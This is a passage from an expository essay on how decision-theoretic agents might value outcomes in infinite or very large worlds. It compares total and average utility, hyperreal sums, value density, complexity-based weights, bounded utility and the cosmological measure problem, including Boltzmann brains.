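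Valuing the average over copies would solve the problem, because B would then be worth only one millionth of a unit. But a disaster for a billion copies would then count as no worse than the same disaster for one.

Under the total, the problem gets worse with even larger worlds. A world with a weight of 10⁻¹² and 10¹⁸ copies can contribute a million units, far more than the thousand from the billion-copy world. If the number of copies keeps growing faster than the weights shrink, the expected total has no finite value. The St Petersburg gamble has the same structure. It pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ for every positive whole number n, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A world with infinitely many copies outweighs every finite world on the list if it has any positive weight at all.

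### When both totals are infinite

An agent with infinitely many copies can't always compare policies by their total value, even if it is certain which world it is in. A policy that gives every copy 1 unit totals 1 + 1 + 1 + …, and one that gives every copy 2 units totals 2 + 2 + 2 + …. Both sums are infinite, and the standard theory of sums has only one positive infinity, so they are equal. An agent that picks the policy with the highest sum therefore has no reason to prefer 2 units to 1.

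Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call this problem "infinitarian paralysis". If the universe contains infinite value, many theories seem to imply that none of our options is better than any other. If it also contains infinite suffering, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

Comparing policies copy by copy settles the simplest case, where every copy gets 2 units under one policy and 1 under the other. This works whenever one policy is better for some copies and worse for none. It doesn't help if one policy gives 3 units to half of the copies and nothing to the rest, while another gives every copy 1. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite utility*, discusses the philosopher Amanda Askell's result that comparing worlds person by person leaves "most" pairs of infinite worlds unranked. He argues that a broad class of these pairs does have a strict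 ranking.

Another approach is to value infinite sums with a richer set of numbers. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with many different infinite and infinitely small ones. He represents each sum by the list of its running totals. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the list 1, 2, 3, …, which represents a number he calls ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … has the list 2, 4, 6, …, which represents 2ω. A policy that gives every copy 2 units is therefore exactly twice as good as one that gives every copy 1 unit. If one copy then receives an extra 7 units, the total rises by exactly 7, so small local acts count too.

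Two lists represent the same hyperreal number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large. Either the set of odd positions or the set of even positions must be large, but not both, and nothing in the problem determines which. The choice doesn't affect the sums above, but it does affect 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. The sum is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions are large and −ω/2 if the even ones are. Ord treats whether the sum is positive as indeterminate. Adding 7 to one of its terms raises the sum by 7 in either case, so an agent could compare two acts that differ only in a few places even if it couldn't say whether the world was good overall.

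The running totals depend on the order in which the agent counts its copies, so the method needs an order that isn't arbitrary. Suppose half of the copies win 1 unit and the rest get nothing. If winners and losers alternate in the list, the total is about ω/2. But the agent could list two losers after each winner without ever running out of either, and the total would then be about ω/3, even though every copy gets the same amount as before.

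### Value per unit of volume

One obvious way to compare policies is to use the copies' positions in space. An agent can add up the value inside a sphere, divide by the sphere's volume, and see what the result approaches as the sphere grows. If copies occur with an average density of ρ, a policy that gives each copy 1 unit of value has a value density of ρ, and a policy that gives each copy 2 units has a value density of 2ρ. A policy that gives half the copies 3 units and the rest nothing has a value density of 1.5ρ, so it ranks between the other two, provided the copies that receive 3 units are spread evenly through space.

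On this measure, no single local act makes any difference. Saving a million lives on Earth adds a million divided by the sphere's volume, and that amount approaches zero as the sphere grows. The same is true of saving everyone in the observable region. A CDT agent that counts only what its own body causes would conclude that nothing it does matters.

A UDT agent chooses an output for every place where its program receives the same input. If those places have a density of ρ and the output saves one life at each, the policy saves ρ lives per unit of volume. Using Tegmark's estimate of the distance to a person's nearest copy, ρ would be roughly one per 10^(3 × 10^29) cubic metres. This is tiny but greater than zero, and it multiplies the value of every option equally, so the agent can drop it and compare what each option does in one place. This makes the infinite case as easy as the walker's.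 An EDT agent can reach the same answer by treating its act as evidence of what its copies do. Knobe and colleagues find a similar division in the doomsday argument, concluding that in an infinite universe it applies only to effects that change the average lifetime of all civilisations, not to those that affect ours alone.

The CDT agent can avoid this problem by adding up only the differences between two worlds, provided they differ in finitely many places. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) applies this method to someone who values average welfare. If they live in an infinite world but can affect only a finite part of it, they should compare each life they might create with the average welfare of everyone else. If that average is 5, creating someone with a welfare of 7 counts as a gain of 2, and creating someone with a welfare of 4 counts as a loss of 1. A policy of creating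 people with a welfare of 7 everywhere would raise the average itself, and a policy of creating people with a welfare of 4 everywhere would lower it, so on this point an agent that counts only its own effects agrees with one that chooses for all its copies.

Some arrangements have no density of value. For example, a point could be surrounded by an endless series of shells, each ten times as wide as everything inside it, with happy inhabitants in every other shell and nobody in the rest. As a sphere centred on that point grows, the value per unit of volume keeps rising and falling and never converges. The definition of relative frequency in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* therefore requires that a limit exists and is the same from every starting point.

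Using the density of copies doesn't prevent swamping either. If a hypothesis has a weight of one in a million but its copies are a billion times as dense, it has the same thousandfold advantage as the large world had before.

Many people object that location shouldn't matter morally at all. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* acknowledges that this approach, which it calls expansionism, departs from traditional consequentialism by giving location moral relevance. It replies that a theory of infinite worlds can't meet every demand, because nobody can construct a ranking rule that ignores even finite changes of location and also has certain other attractive properties.

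An invented example shows why some such conflict is unavoidable. An endless corridor has one person in each room, and every second person is happy while the rest are miserable. Then half of the happy people become miserable, so only every fourth person is happy. That is surely worse, because some people have lost and nobody has gained. But there are still infinitely many happy and infinitely many miserable people, so moving people between rooms could have produced the same pattern without changing anyone's mood. Someone who is completely indifferent to position therefore has to call the two patterns equally good.

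In flat space, moving people can change the density only if there is no limit on how far they move. If everyone moves less than some fixed distance, only people near the sphere's surface can cross it, and the surface grows more slowly than the volume. In open space, the surface grows as fast as the volume, so even short moves can change the density if infinitely many people make them.

### Weights for copies that are hard to locate

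An agent can also make an infinite sum finite by giving distant copies less weight. If each copy measures distance from itself, its values are indexical. Two copies would then favour different neighbourhoods, and UDT could not represent that preference. The copies agree if they all measure distance from one fixed place, but someone has to choose that place.

With complexity weights, a general rule determines this choice. The rule uses a universal computer, which is one that can run any program. A program L bits long has a weight of 2^(−L), and the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1 because no valid program on this computer is the beginning of a longer one. Each copy's weight is the total weight of the programs that produce its experiences. Supporters usually assume that the shortest of these programs first describes a world and then specifies where in that world to look. If so,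 a copy that takes ten more bits to locate than another in the same world has about a thousandth of the other's weight.

This approach is called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". Dai suggested the idea in the late 1990s and later rejected it.

If the copies' weights add up to W, giving each copy 1 unit is worth W and giving each copy 2 units is worth 2W. A single local act also has some value, whereas it has none under the density rule. The total value is finite as long as no copy's gain or loss can exceed some fixed size.

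The same weights can cover different universes. Suppose an agent lives in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and wants as many gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid) as possible. Its designers could extend its goal beyond that one grid by defining its utility over all infinite strings of bits, with a fixed method for decoding a string into the history of a Game of Life grid. The agent would then also value gliders simulated on a computer in our universe, because a fairly short program could simulate our universe and read the grid from the computer's memory.

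A multiversal utility function of this kind treats part of a universe as a universe in its own right, which has an odd effect on time discounting. Suppose the agent halves the value of a benefit for each year after the start of a history. After 1,000 years the discount factor is 2^(−1000), which is practically zero. But the agent's list also includes a history that begins in year 1,000, and specifying that starting point takes only about ten extra bits. The benefit therefore keeps about a thousandth of its value, so the agent cares a good deal about the distant future despite its steep discounting.

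Complexity weights violate indifference to position more severely than density does. Suppose an agent numbers its copies and can describe the number 10^100 in 40 bits. A typical 100-digit number takes about 332 bits, because the shortest way to describe it is to write it out. Copy 10^100 would then have nearly 10^88 times the weight of a copy with a typical 100-digit number, though their lives are identical. An agent with these weights should let billions of copies with typical numbers suffer to spare copy 10^100 a moment's discomfort.

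The weights also depend on the programming language. Switching languages can change a weight by a factor of up to about 2^K, where K is the length in bits of a program that translates one language into the other. This does limited harm when an agent uses the weights to predict what it will see, since enough evidence will correct poor initial weights. But no observation could correct the weights when they measure how much the agent cares. No one can calculate the weights exactly either, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given output. It is also unclear whether the shortest programs have separate parts for the world and the location.

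A defender of complexity-based weights can answer that an agent must give less weight to remote places, or the countless strange things that happen in them will dominate its choices. That is a good reason to use some weights, but a weak reason to base them on complexity. A more modest interpretation is that complexity sets an upper limit on how much an agent can care about a place. An agent of finite complexity can't have a special concern for a place it can't specify, and a rule that singles out one remote copy must be long enough to describe where that copy is. The agent can still care less than the limit allows about places that are simple to specify, such as those at round-number coordinates.

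### A ceiling on utility

Bounded utility takes the opposite approach, leaving the copies' weights alone and limiting how much any world can be worth. For example, a world with a total of n units could have a utility of

n/(n + 1,000)

which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. In the choice between the small world and the one with a billion copies, A is now worth about 0.001 and B about 0.000001, so the agent acts for the world it believes in. The St Petersburg gamble also has a finite value.

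The ceiling doesn't help an agent that is certain it has infinitely many copies. Giving each copy 1 unit and giving each copy 2 units both bring the world's value to its limit of 1, so the policies are tied again. The agent would have to apply the ceiling to something that can differ between infinite worlds, such as the density of value, and would then face that method's problems.

Ord thinks bounded utility has a serious drawback, because it changes how an agent ranks options even when everything is finite. With the formula above, helping 1,000 people by 1 unit each for certain is worth 0.5, and a 40% chance of helping a million people is worth just under 0.4. The agent chooses the certain option, although the gamble would help 400 times as many people on average. Ord argues that it is premature to accept such drawbacks to escape a technical problem that has a technical solution. His hyperreal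 values make infinite totals comparable, but a world worth ω still swamps any finite world, even at a weight of one in a million. Someone who finds that unacceptable still has a reason to bound utility.

A bound also makes the value of a local act depend on distant lives that the agent will never encounter. In an otherwise empty world, 1 unit adds about 0.001, but in a world that already contains a million units elsewhere, it adds only about a millionth of that. An agent unsure how full the universe is would therefore choose mainly for the possible worlds that are nearly empty, which seems as unreasonable as choosing only for the largest world.

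### When the choice of weights decides the policy

Cosmologists face a version of this difficulty, called the measure problem. *The Observer Class Hypothesis* (Garrett, 2011) describes it as the question of how to define probabilities in the infinite volumes that eternal inflation creates. Proposed solutions use some form of cutoff so that the calculation includes only finitely many observers. Some measures consider the observations along a single path through spacetime, and others sample whole volumes.

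Counting everything that exists up to some late cutoff time looks reasonable but leads to the youngness paradox, in which typical observers belong to the earliest civilisation that could have formed after their big bang. Suppose ten times as many new regions form in each period as in the one before, and civilisation appears after five periods in 1% of regions and after eight in the rest. At the cutoff, about 1,000 times as many regions are old enough for an early civilisation as for a late one. The early civilisations therefore outnumber the late ones by 0.01 × 1,000 to 0.99, and make up about 91% of the total. If the agent instead follows each region for eight periods from its own beginning, early civilisations make up 1%.

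The two figures don't converge as we count for longer before stopping. Suppose copies of one program live in both kinds of civilisation and can't tell which kind they are in. A certain output gains 1 unit for each copy in an early civilisation and loses 1 for each copy in a late one. Its average value is 0.82 with the first cutoff and −0.98 with the second. Even if the copies agreed about all the physics and the value of every outcome, the right policy would still depend on the cutoff.

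Boltzmann brains, the lone brains that random motion might produce after the stars have died, raise the same problem. If that motion continues forever, the copies with a given set of memories would eventually include far more Boltzmann brains than ordinary people.

Boltzmann brains usually fall apart before they can act, so a UDT agent can ignore them unless an option brings a quick benefit. Suppose an agent can either enjoy a pleasant thought now, for 1 unit of utility, or start a project that will bring 10 units next year. A Boltzmann brain can have the pleasant thought but won't last long enough to benefit from the project. If a fraction b of the total weight belongs to Boltzmann brains, the thought is worth 1 and the project is worth 10(1 − b), so the thought is better if b is above 0.9.

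Counting every copy over endless time pushes b towards 1, which favours the pleasant thought. Cutting off the count while the stars are still shining keeps b close to zero, which strongly favours the project. Complexity weights probably favour the project too, because locating one particular fluctuation in the distant future usually takes a very long program.

A common objection to taking Boltzmann brains seriously is that someone who believed they were one would have no reason to trust the memories and measurements that led them to the theory. This is a fair objection to the belief, but a UDT agent can't use it to set b, because the agent never asks which kind of copy it is. According to Garrett, cosmologists hope that the correct measure will make ordinary experiences like ours typical, though he calls this an open question. The agent can't settle it by observation, because ordinary copies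 and Boltzmann brains with the same memories receive the same input.
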